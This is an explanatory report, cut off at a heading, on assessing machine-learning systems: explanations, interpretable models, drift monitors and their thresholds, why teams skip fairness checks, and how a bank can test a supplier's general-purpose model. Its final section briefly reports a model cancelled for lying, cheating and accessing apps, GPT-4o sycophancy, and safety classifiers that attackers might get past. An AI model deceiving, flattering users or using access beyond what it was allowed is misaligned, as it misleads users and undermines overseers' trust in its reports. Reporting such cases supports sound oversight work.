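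In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients described in short case histories. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that highlighted the parts of an X-ray the model relied on didn't significantly reduce this harm, even though those parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis.

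Explanations work better as evidence for a specific claim that an expert can check. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) tried this in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, using a model that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator. A safety argument breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. One such claim, which explanations can support, is that the model relies on medically relevant inputs. Jia and colleagues concluded that explanations are valuable evidence but can't establish safety by themselves.

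### Choosing an interpretable model at the start

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use models people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scoring tables. She points out that an explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in places, because one that matched the model perfectly would be just as complicated. She also argues that on tables of meaningful inputs, such as income and debts, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. Underspecification supports her case, because if many different models are equally accurate, one of them may well be simple.

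In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death with a model that adds up a separate, visible effect for each input and for some pairs of inputs. These effects showed that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. Asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia, but hospitals had treated these patients more intensively, so more of them survived. Because the asthma effect was a separate part of the model, the researchers could correct it without retraining the whole model.

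Readable models are harder to build for images and text, and people can still overlook their mistakes. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people who could see how a simple model calculated apartment prices were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overwhelmed the participants. These were members of the public, so specialists might do better.

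Epic's first sepsis model failed even though it was a logistic regression, one of the more readable kinds of model. Its replacement is harder to read but predicts sepsis better. A readable formula helps only if someone who understands the subject examines it and has the power to change it.

A sensible approach for the bank is to train a readable model early, compare it with a complicated one, and use the readable one if they are about equally accurate. An assessment team that receives only a finished model can't make that choice. If it asks for a different type of model just before release, the developers will have to repeat the training and every check that followed.

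## What do drift monitors detect, and what happens after an alert?

The tests described so far use data the bank collected before releasing its model. After the release, the applicants and the economy keep changing. A drift monitor compares recent data with a reference sample, usually taken from the training data, and sends an alert when the two differ by more than a set amount.

### Two kinds of change

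Suppose the bank starts advertising to students. More applicants now have low incomes, but people with a given income and debt level repay as often as before. Engineers call this change in the inputs data drift or covariate shift. The relationship the model learned between these inputs and repayment still holds, but the model may make more mistakes if its training data included few students.

Now suppose interest rates rise sharply. The same kinds of people apply, but more of them default. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A monitor that examines only applications can't detect it, because the applications look the same.

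Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), and concept drift is a change in the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X). A recession can cause both. But *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) uses "concept drift" for both kinds of change, so staff who receive a "concept drift" alert should check what the monitor measures.

Most monitors look for changes in inputs. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that these changes were among the things teams monitored most. Only two sources described monitoring concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. This is probably because teams receive inputs with every application but learn the outcomes late or never.

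### Two measures that disagree

Suppose the bank divides the applicants in its training data into four income bins with 25% in each. Among recent applicants, the bins hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from lowest income to highest.

The population stability index (PSI) adds up a term for each bin:

PSI = Σ (share now − share in training) × ln(share now ÷ share in training)

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative shares, meaning the share of applicants at or below each income.

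| Income bin | In training | Now | Adds to PSI | Cumulative, training | Cumulative, now | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 | 25% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 | 50% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 | 75% | 90% | 0.15 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The PSI is about 0.23. According to *Machine Learning Model Monitoring*, a guide from the software company Domo, values above 0.2 typically call for investigation, so the bank would get an alert. The KS statistic is exactly 0.20. If the bank applied a rule to it that requires more than 0.20, like the retraining rule in Hossain and colleagues' heart-disease pipeline, the rule would not trigger.

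The two limits are on different scales, although they look alike. The PSI responds strongly to proportional changes, so the shrinking top bin contributes 60% of the total. The PSI also ignores the order of the bins, whereas the KS statistic is larger when people move in one direction, as they do here. If the bank used exact incomes instead of bins, the KS statistic might exceed 0.20, because the largest gap could lie inside a bin.

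### What a drift score leaves out

Neither number shows whether the model's predictions got worse. Suppose the model's error rate within each income bin stays the same, and only the number of people in each bin changes. The effect on the overall error rate depends on where the model was already weak:

| Error rate by bin, lowest income to highest | Overall error before | Overall error now |
|---|---|---|
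| 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% | 16% | 21% |
| 15%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% | 16% | 12% |

The PSI is 0.23 in all three cases, but the model gets worse in the first and better in the third. If concept drift occurred at the same time, the error rates within the bins would also change, and the PSI would still be 0.23.

An overall score can also miss a change in a small group. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants, and a local factory closure pushes all of them into the lowest income bin while group A stays the same. The overall PSI is 0.03 and the KS statistic is 0.075, so neither rule would trigger an alert. The bank would have to monitor group B separately, which requires knowing who belongs to it.

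### Why monitoring is easy to add late

A basic drift monitor needs only a reference sample and copies of the model's inputs and predictions. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that send a copy of each request to separate monitoring software. The prediction service doesn't wait for the result, so monitoring doesn't delay applicants' decisions. Some of these systems compress complicated inputs into fewer numbers before comparing them.

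An operations team can therefore monitor a model that it didn't build. Cloud companies sell monitoring as a service. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes one that checks models running on Amazon's platform for data drift, concept drift, bias, and changes in how much each input contributes to predictions. Of the four kinds of responsible-AI check, drift monitoring is the easiest to add to a finished pipeline.

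Developers can make a drift monitor more useful by planning it before release. *Augur* (2022) proposes testing during development how a model reacts to drift, then using the results to choose what to monitor. Its experiments altered either the inputs or how common each outcome was, and compared several drift measures with the resulting loss of performance.

No measure was best for every purpose. Nirujan and colleagues report that Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence could give an early sign of change, while energy distance built up steadier evidence of lasting decline. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, and the population stability index (PSI) is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Energy distance compares how far apart values are between the two samples with how far apart they are within each sample. A bank that tests these measures before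 release can set its alert threshold at a level where its own model starts to fail, instead of using 0.2 from a guide.

There is little evidence about how well monitors work in practice. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report tests in live use. Most of the 45 are promotional pages for commercial tools.

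### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To measure whether predictions have got worse, the bank needs to know the actual outcomes, which it learns late for borrowers and never for the applicants it refused. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes will detect a rise in defaults only after many of the loans have gone bad. The bank can watch for earlier signs, such as missed first payments, but it has to check that these still predict defaults as well as they used to.

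Another problem arises when the organisation acts on a prediction and prevents the predicted event. Suppose the bank uses a second model to find borrowers who are about to miss a payment, and staff offer them a payment plan. The model flags 100 people, of whom 60 would have missed a payment. The plan helps 40 of them pay on time, so the bank records only 20 missed payments. The model was right about 60% of the people it flagged, but the bank would calculate 20% from its records. If the bank retrains on these records, the new model will rate such borrowers as safe, and the bank may stop helping them.

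Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, found this problem in several companies through seven focus groups with 37 people who work on machine learning systems in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Two of the seven teams deal with it by making predictions for a small group of cases and not acting on them. This shows what happens without the intervention, but the people in that group lose any benefit from it. Two other teams could not do this because of regulation or business risk.

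### Too many alerts

The KS statistic often comes with a significance test, which asks whether chance could explain the gap. In large samples, chance explains very little, so the test flags changes that don't matter. For two samples of n people each, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is larger than about 1.36 × √(2/n):

| People in each sample | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
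| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |

With 100,000 people in each sample, the bank would get an alert if the share of applicants earning less than £30,000 rose from 50% to 50.7%. The PSI measures the size of a change, so large samples don't inflate it, but small ones do. With ten bins and 100 people in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of nearly 0.2. A separate monitor for group B could therefore raise many false alarms.

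Some real changes in data are also normal. For example, December's loan applicants may always differ from the yearly average. Cobb and Van Looveren point out in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* that recent data often shouldn't be expected to look like a random sample of past data. Their method tests for differences that a permitted change in context, such as the time of year, wouldn't explain.

If most alerts turn out not to matter, staff start to ignore them, a problem engineers call alert fatigue. Problems with alert quality and thresholds came up in 15 of the sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed. One participant in Leest and colleagues' study said it was easy to see measurements go up or down, but "they naturally go up or down". The participant's team treats a change as important only if several signals move together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in predictions. This rule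 produces fewer false alarms but could miss a fault that affects only one signal.

### A registry for medical imaging

In radiology, a written report accompanies almost every scan, so hospitals can get a substitute for ground truth much sooner than a bank can. The American College of Radiology uses these reports in Assess-AI, a registry that monitors AI software in hospitals. According to the ICE Community, the registry covers 12 uses, including finding bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and fractures in the neck.

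Each hospital submits the imaging software's results, the radiologists' reports with identifying details removed, and information about patients and scanners. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explains that a language model then determines from each report whether, for example, the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry calculates how often the language model's answers match the imaging software's results. Hospitals can compare their agreement rates with those of similar hospitals and with national figures.

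ACR calls the language model's answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist checks each one and the model can make mistakes. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, found that a group of language models gave more consistent and reliable answers than a single one. But even a perfect reading of the report would repeat the radiologist's errors. If the radiologist saw the software's result before writing the report, the two might agree partly because the result influenced the radiologist.

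A high agreement rate can also mislead. If 30 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, software that never reports bleeding will agree with the radiologists 97% of the time. The registry also reports how often findings occur, which would expose a failure this extreme, but smaller failures would be harder to see.

When agreement between the AI software and the reports falls, hospital staff have to find out why. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of an upgrade to a scanner's software. Staff who sort results by scanner and software version might find that agreement fell only on upgraded machines. They can open the scans on which the AI software and the report disagree, and then contact the vendor, switch the AI software off or return to an earlier version of it. The hospital usually can't retrain AI software it has bought, so a lasting repair depends on the vendor.

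The article describes scenarios rather than measured improvements in care, and two of its three authors work for ACR. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully using the registry, though dozens more were joining.

### Finding the cause

Diagnosing a problem is much less automated than detecting it. In Naveed and colleagues' review, the most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources, was working out which part of a system had caused a problem. The cause is often faulty data rather than a change in the world. Six of Leest and colleagues' seven focus groups described problems such as missing, outdated or corrupted data.

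These faults can take a long time to find. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. Another spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the system that imported its data. Two teams had automatically generated diagrams of how data moved through their pipelines, and one used its diagram to find a faulty filter quickly. Many of the others relied on what colleagues knew or noticed. The study is based on participants' accounts, which the researchers didn't check against alert settings or incident records.

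Leest and other researchers have proposed a more systematic approach, which Nirujan and colleagues describe in their review. Engineers draw a causal graph that links outside events, data processing and the model's predictions. When a monitor detects a shift, software uses Shapley values to divide it among possible sources on the graph. If the loan model's average score falls, for example, the software might attribute most of the drop to the step that imports incomes and little to a real change in applicants. The result depends on someone drawing the graph correctly and keeping it up to date. None of the 37 focus group participants used causal graphs like this in production.

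### Deciding whether to retrain

Some pipelines retrain a model automatically after a drift alert, but retraining is the right response to only some causes:

| What happened | Sensible response for the bank |
|---|---|
| A supplier started sending monthly incomes instead of annual ones | Correct the data and review the decisions it affected |
| More students applied, and the model works well for them | Keep the model and update the monitor's reference sample |
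| More students applied, and the model ranks them badly | Collect more records of students, then retrain |
| Similar applicants now default more often | Tighten lending for now, then retrain when enough new outcomes are available |
| A payment system failure made many borrowers late for one month | Keep the model and correct or exclude that month's labels |

In the first case, retraining could do harm because the new model might be fitted to monthly incomes and then fail when the supplier corrected its mistake. MLflow's *Why Monitor Model Drift in Production* warns that retraining in response to a data fault wastes computing time and delays the repair.

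A participant in Leest and colleagues' study described a similar problem after retraining a model on data from a temporary event. The model adapted to the event, and its performance fell once the event ended. In *Matchmaker*, Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues found that the accuracy of two models in use at a large cloud provider fell by up to 40% at times, even though the company retrained them often.

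Going back to an earlier model helps if the latest release caused the problem. It probably won't help after a rise in interest rates, because the earlier model was also trained on data from a time when fewer people defaulted. The bank could send more applications to loan officers while it waits for new outcomes, but that costs money and the officers may have biases of their own.

After the bank retrains the model, the old assessment results no longer apply, because equally accurate models can behave differently. Any group thresholds the bank chose for the old model's scores may also produce unequal error rates with the new model's scores. The bank therefore has to repeat its fairness and robustness checks on fresh labelled data.

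Those labels are hardest to get just after conditions change. Few loans made since the interest rate rise will have reached an outcome, and only some of those will have gone to group B. The bank can test the new model on older loans, which measures fairness under conditions that no longer exist, or it can keep using a model it knows is out of date while it waits for enough new loans to reach an outcome. The monitoring team can raise the alert, but the developers and lending staff have to make that choice.

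## Why do teams leave out assessments they have the tools to run?

A basic fairness check takes little effort once a team has a trained model and suitable test data. The audit in the heart-disease pipeline took 41 seconds, and *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) covers 13 open-source libraries that detect bias. Many teams still skip these checks. The evidence about why comes mostly from interviews with people who build machine learning systems, and partly from the code they publish.

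### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people in companies do responsible-AI work. That work includes policies and documentation as well as assessments. Of these studies, 106 mainly used interviews, with an average of 27 participants each. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only three studied people while they worked, and only two ran controlled experiments.

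The same three obstacles come up throughout this research:

- More than 120 papers found that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other development.
- More than 120 found that the people responsible for it lack expertise or training.
- More than 100 found that guidance and tools are too abstract for real pipelines.

At least 81 papers must report both of the first two, because there are only 161 in total. A company that trains its staff but gives them no extra time may therefore see little improvement.

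These are counts of papers, not companies, so they don't show how often teams skip a check. People who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues. They may be more frustrated than average, but they may also work for companies that do more about ethics than average. Most participants were in the United States, the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Few studies looked specifically at generative AI. All nine reviewers had written papers that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but were partly summarising their own work.

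Because this research includes so few experiments, it provides better evidence of how the obstacles work than of how much would change if a company removed them.

### Who pays for the delay

If a fairness check would delay the bank's loan model by a month, the lending department would lose a month of extra profit, and the product manager would have to explain why. If the bank skips the check, the harm falls on creditworthy people in group B who don't get loans, and they are unlikely to find out that the model treated them unfairly. The people who decide whether to run the check therefore lose something only if they run it.

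Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often meet resistance from senior managers when responsible-AI work would cost money or delay a launch. The pressure is stronger in startups, where some staff recognise the need to test for bias but the company may run out of money before it can release a product.

Checks at the end of a project also lose time to delays in every earlier stage. Say the bank allows ten weeks for data and training and two weeks for assessment, with a fixed launch date. If data and training overrun by 15%, or a week and a half, the assessment loses three-quarters of its time. The assessors often can't prevent this, because product teams set the schedule and budget. In interviews by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025), which the review cites, practitioners said lack of time had limited them to superficial tests for bias.

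A team that expects to launch anyway has little reason to look for a problem it won't have time to fix. With half a week left, the bank's staff could calculate the equalised odds difference, but they couldn't collect more records from group B or redefine what counts as a good borrower.

### Who owns the result, and who can stop a launch

Version 12 of the loan model might fail because it ranks applicants in group B badly. Data engineers chose which records to keep, lending staff defined repayment, developers trained the model, and the compliance department set the limit, so each group can reasonably argue that another should fix the problem. If the bank bought the model, its supplier can argue the same.

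Following the failure through all these departments has to be someone's job, but Deng and colleagues found that responsible-AI teams are often severely understaffed. Companies tend to assign the engineers who could run fairness tests to building models instead. The remaining staff take on work outside their roles, and many describe burnout. Some practitioners say colleagues avoid responsible-AI work for this reason, which leaves even fewer people who know how to do it.

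An owner also needs authority. A data scientist can report that a model is unfair, but if the product manager makes the release decision, the person who would bear the consequences of a delay also decides whether it is necessary. Hadley and colleagues (2024), whose work the review describes, proposed algorithm review boards modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. Such boards remain rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, money or a connection to everyday development, so they may learn about a model too late to influence it.

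### Tools that people can run but not interpret

A toolkit such as Fairlearn can calculate a dozen fairness measures in seconds, but the user has to know which one suits the decision. In interview studies from 2021 to 2025, people who wanted to use such toolkits often didn't understand how disparate impact differs from equal opportunity. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that many practitioners ran all of a toolkit's measures without understanding them, then picked some to argue their model was fair. A team could easily do this with the loan model by reporting its false positive rates, which are equal, and leaving out its true positive rates, which are not.

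The knowledge gap affects both engineers and compliance staff. Deng and colleagues describe engineers who struggled to explain fairness audit results to managers, and compliance staff who couldn't turn a policy into instructions for engineers. A bank could employ experts in both lending law and machine learning and still have nobody who can write the conditions a model must meet before release.

Published guidance is often too general to help. Bughin (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that companies struggled to apply guidelines from large technology firms, mainly because the guidelines weren't tied to particular stages of development.

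Most assessment tools examine a model's outputs, and practitioners report a shortage of tools for labelling, exploring data and choosing features.

### Using accuracy as a stand-in for fairness

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people about projects in 23 countries. They didn't mention fairness when recruiting, so their participants were less likely than most to have a special interest in it.

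Eleven of the 26 participants judged fairness by ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy or the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. One participant considered a COVID-19 model fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Twelve did little or no fairness evaluation, and only three used explicit fairness measures such as demographic parity. These three categories can overlap.

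The loan model is 82% accurate, so it would pass that test. Calculating accuracy separately for each group would at least reveal a problem, since the model is correct for 86% of people in group A and 78% in group B. But accuracy combines two kinds of error that affect people differently. A creditworthy applicant whom the bank refuses goes without a loan, while an applicant who gets a loan and defaults ends up in debt.

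Boufaied and colleagues asked how teams balanced fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Sixteen participants left fairness out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value. When asked to choose, 16 put new features ahead of fairness. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said the project had no fairness requirement, "so there wasn't a trade off".

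The lack of a written requirement may explain more skipped assessments than open opposition does. If nobody writes down a fairness requirement at the start, the team never has to decide against it. Deadlines and features get attention without special effort because customers or managers ask about them.

The study is small, and its participants averaged about four and a half years' experience. Some were researchers rather than product developers. Others worked on subjects such as wireless communication and remote sensing, where comparing men and women might make no sense. Some of the 12 who did little or no fairness evaluation may therefore not have needed it. On the other hand, the interviewers explained fairness to participants who didn't know the term, which could have made their later answers sound better informed than their usual work.

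### What developers' code shows

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Code gives more direct evidence, at least for projects that developers make public.

Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined the 85 open-source projects that Nirujan and colleagues cite for their poor logging of fairness measures. They chose these projects because each one used at least one responsible-AI library. They then counted the function calls, meaning the places where a project's code uses a library:

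| Purpose of the library function | Function calls | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 5,120 | 26 |
| Transparency and explainability | 439 | 47 |
| Fairness | 118 | 14 |
| Security and safety | 55 | 3 |

Privacy tools accounted for 89% of the calls, but more projects used explanation tools. Fairness tools were a distant third by both measures, even among developers who had chosen to install a responsible-AI library.

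Foalem and colleagues also found 2,937 logging statements in the projects, which are lines of code that save information while a program runs, and classified a random sample of 340. Of these, 249 recorded only general information, such as debugging messages. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded model performance and 15 recorded model weights. The purpose of the other 11 was unclear. None recorded a fairness or explanation measure. If such statements made up 1% of the total, a random sample of 340 would include none of them only about 3% of the time, so they probably make up less than 1%.

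The absence of explanation results is more notable than the absence of fairness results, because 47 projects used explanation functions and only 14 used fairness functions. Developers may have looked at a chart without saving it, or saved the results elsewhere. Either way, an auditor relying on the logs couldn't tell which explanations developers had seen before releasing a model. The researchers also surveyed the projects' contributors, but only 22 of the 2,735 people they emailed replied, too few to explain the pattern.

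Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, studied a broader group of projects. They began with 53,925 that listed one of eight MLOps tools as a dependency. They kept only Python projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) and removed tutorials and examples, which left 1,557. They analysed the 969 whose code used at least one of the tools. Four of the eight tools show the contrast between tracking experiments and checking models:

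| Tool | Main purpose | Projects using it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | Recording training runs | 447 |
| MLflow | Recording training runs and storing models | 400 |
| Evidently AI | Checking data and monitoring models, including for drift | 23 |
| Deepchecks | Testing data and models | 5 |

Only 24 projects ran any of the eight tools from GitHub's automated workflows, where a team might put a release gate. In most projects, a developer would therefore have to remember to run a check.

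These figures can't show how many companies monitor drift. Zampetti and colleagues suggest that many open-source projects never serve real users, so they have nothing to monitor. Companies keep most of their production code private and may buy monitoring from a cloud provider.

The difference in use is still consistent with developers' incentives. A developer can start recording experiments by adding a few lines of code, and the records immediately help them choose a better model. Logging a fairness measure might take just as few lines, but it mainly benefits an auditor or applicants and may give the developer more work.

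### What has improved since 2023

Practice has improved in many companies. In studies from before about 2022, practitioners often described fairness tests as improvised, run after a public complaint or because one employee kept asking for them. Deng and colleagues found that studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated roles, in-house testing procedures and regular use of toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360. Some developers now call fairness testing a habit, and some teams consider possible bias while they are still deciding what to predict. At some companies, good documentation of model evaluations counts towards an employee's performance targets.

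Vaast (2025), one of the studies in the review, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons over time involve different people each time. As companies create specialist roles, researchers can find more specialists to interview, so some of the apparent progress in those comparisons may come from a change in who takes part.

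The interviews by Boufaied and colleagues suggest that not all teams have made this progress. Most of their participants worked in teams of four to 12 people, and few used explicit fairness measures. Even in the same year, a small team with a client waiting for its product can have very different habits from a large technology company with a responsible-AI department.

### When paperwork replaces change

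An organisation can add policies and committees without doing more assessment. Symbolic compliance means adopting documents, committees or reviews that satisfy a rule without changing what an organisation does or the risks it creates. The idea comes from legal scholarship. Edelman studied how companies responded to anti-discrimination law, whose requirements were vague. Companies set up formal procedures, and courts treated these as evidence of good faith even if the companies treated employees the same as before. Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy law.

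The same thing could happen at the bank without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a new policy requires a fairness review of every model but doesn't define one. A team with half a week left writes two paragraphs about the importance of fairness, and a committee checks only that the section isn't empty. The next internal report lists every model as reviewed, so managers see no reason to pay for more testing.

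In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners often feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise, and some said documentation had already become one. The reviewers conclude only that symbolic compliance may be emerging. To measure it, researchers would have to compare companies' paperwork with their release decisions, which outsiders rarely see.

Public model documentation gives some idea of how often teams leave out assessments. A model card, for example, is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups, and its ethical risks. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) examined 132 documents for models from companies, GitHub and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers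 had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support their statements. The researchers checked only whether a topic appeared, not whether the information was correct or complete.

Hugging Face had promoted model cards by giving developers instructions and displaying each model's description under the label "Model Card". Of the 50 descriptions that Bhat and colleagues sampled from the site, only one discussed bias or ethics. On average, the descriptions contained about as much information as those on GitHub that weren't presented as model cards. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but a customer couldn't tell that from the document.

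A bank could check for symbolic compliance by counting how often an assessment has changed, delayed or stopped a model. If none has, either the bank's models are very good or its reviews have no effect, and the bank should investigate which is true.

### What gets teams to run assessments

Regulation is the most widely supported motive for responsible-AI work. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite the risk of breaking a law to persuade managers to fund this work, and that companies sometimes start preparing before a law takes effect. Practitioners in European countries were consistently more aware of responsible AI and often attributed this to EU data protection law. Privacy ranked first in four surveys that ranked principles, and it has had strong legal protection for longer than most of the others.

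This evidence comes mostly from what practitioners told researchers, and Europe differs from other regions in more than its laws. Regulation also doesn't guarantee good tests. In studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely supplied the expertise or support to do it. Legal pressure can also weaken, as it has for US lenders since the federal government stopped supporting disparate impact claims in credit.

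Customer demand can prompt assessments faster than legal risk can, because a lost sale is easier to see than a possible lawsuit. The review cites two studies, by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and Schor and colleagues (2024), in which explainability work gained support once customers asked for more transparent systems. Two studies are limited evidence, and the finding may not extend to fairness. Applicants rejected by a loan model have little influence as customers, and those approved may never ask how the model affects anyone else.

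Another approach is to design tools with the people who will use them. Of the 161 papers, 19 proposed a new tool or process for a particular industry, application or stage of development. One of these tools, Farsight, helps developers identify possible harms while they prototype with a language model. Its designers worked with ten practitioners. Such tools can fit into a normal working day, but practitioners' approval of a design doesn't show that they will keep using it.

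In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) show that staff can approve of remedies they may not be able to carry out. They adapted a safety-engineering method in which analysts go through a process step by step, list what could go wrong, and rate how likely and how serious each problem is. They applied it to recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. Staff agreed that the problems it identified were relevant and that most of the proposed remedies, such as independent review, were appropriate. But they warned that circumstances in their organisations might prevent them from carrying out the remedies.

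The smallest intervention is a reminder while someone is working on the model. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an extension for JupyterLab, where data scientists write code, see results and take notes in one document. DocML opens a panel beside the code listing the sections of a model card, including the one on ethics. When the user clicks on a section, DocML creates a space for it among the code and notes, so the user can write about a decision while they still remember the reasons for it. The finished sections can then go into a model card, so nobody has to reconstruct the project just before release.

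In a lab study with 16 participants, data scientists using DocML thought more deliberately about ethical concerns and adopted better ways of managing their documentation. This is direct evidence that a prompt can affect behaviour, which most of the interview studies can't provide. But the study was small, and no product manager was waiting for the participants to deliver a model. It can't show whether people would still respond to the prompts in the last week before a launch, or whether what they wrote would lead anyone to change a model.

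## How are general-purpose models checked, and what can their customers assess?

The bank built its loan model, so its developers could retrain it when it failed a check. Companies also use many models they didn't build. A supplier trains a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on a huge and varied collection of text, and customers use it for very different tasks. Suppose the bank pays for access to one and builds an assistant that answers borrowers' questions. The bank sends each question to the supplier's computers and receives an answer. It can't inspect the training data or change how the supplier trained the model.

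### What the bank can still do

The bank can test the model on the intended task. Staff could collect 300 real questions from borrowers, write down what a correct answer to each must contain, and grade the model's answers. They could also rewrite each question the way someone still learning English might ask it, and check whether the answers get worse.

If they do, the bank has four options:

| Option | At the bank | Weakness |
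|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Tell the model to pass questions about missed payments to staff | The model may not obey every time |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Block any answer that promises a loan | A filter catches only the faults that somebody expected |
| Limit the use | Let the model draft answers for staff to send | Busy staff may send drafts without reading them properly |
| Decline the model | Keep the call centre | Callers may wait longer, and staff make mistakes too |

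The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes measures that change a model's training or its weights (the numbers it learned), such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Only someone who can train the model can use these measures. The forum says other measures, such as monitoring users and screening for harmful content with classifiers, may also suit companies that build on a model from a supplier.

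The bank's four options only let it work around faults in the model. If the model explains loan terms badly in Polish, for example, the bank can refer Polish speakers to its staff, but it can't improve the model's Polish.

### What the supplier and the customer don't know

The supplier knows how it trained the model but has limited knowledge of how people use it. In its 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference". It also admitted that year that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work. The bank, by contrast, knows its borrowers and its lending rules but can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from its own instructions or from the model's training.

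A customer can also miss a weakness because it tests only the finished product. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of a model that OpenAI released that November. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested several versions, including an early one without the separate classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. That version refused only 2.1% of one set of such requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused them all. Every version with the full safeguards refused them all, so a customer running the same test on the finished product would have missed the weakness. It still mattered because attackers might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

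A bank is unlikely to get this kind of access. It can ask the supplier for test results, but those rarely concern borrowers who have missed a payment.

Responsibility is therefore hard to divide. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an October 2026 policy paper on cybersecurity, proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This works well for a stolen password, but less well when a bank's assistant tells a borrower that skipping a payment does no harm. The bank controls the assistant, but the model's tendency to agree with people may come from training that only the supplier controls.

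### When the supplier updates the model

The bank's test results apply only to the version it tested. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). By 7 October it had published safety documentation for an updated Sol and Luna (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). A bank that spent the two weeks in between testing the September version would have had to repeat its tests before using the new one.

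Customers don't always hear about changes to a model. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. It didn't announce the fifth in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A supplier can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

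Some suppliers let customers stay on a dated version, though usually not forever. A bank that downloads a model with public weights can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but must run the model and fix security problems itself. Either way, the bank should keep its 300 questions and rerun them before it accepts a new version, and also on a schedule in case something changed without notice.

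### Why a fixed pass mark fits poorly

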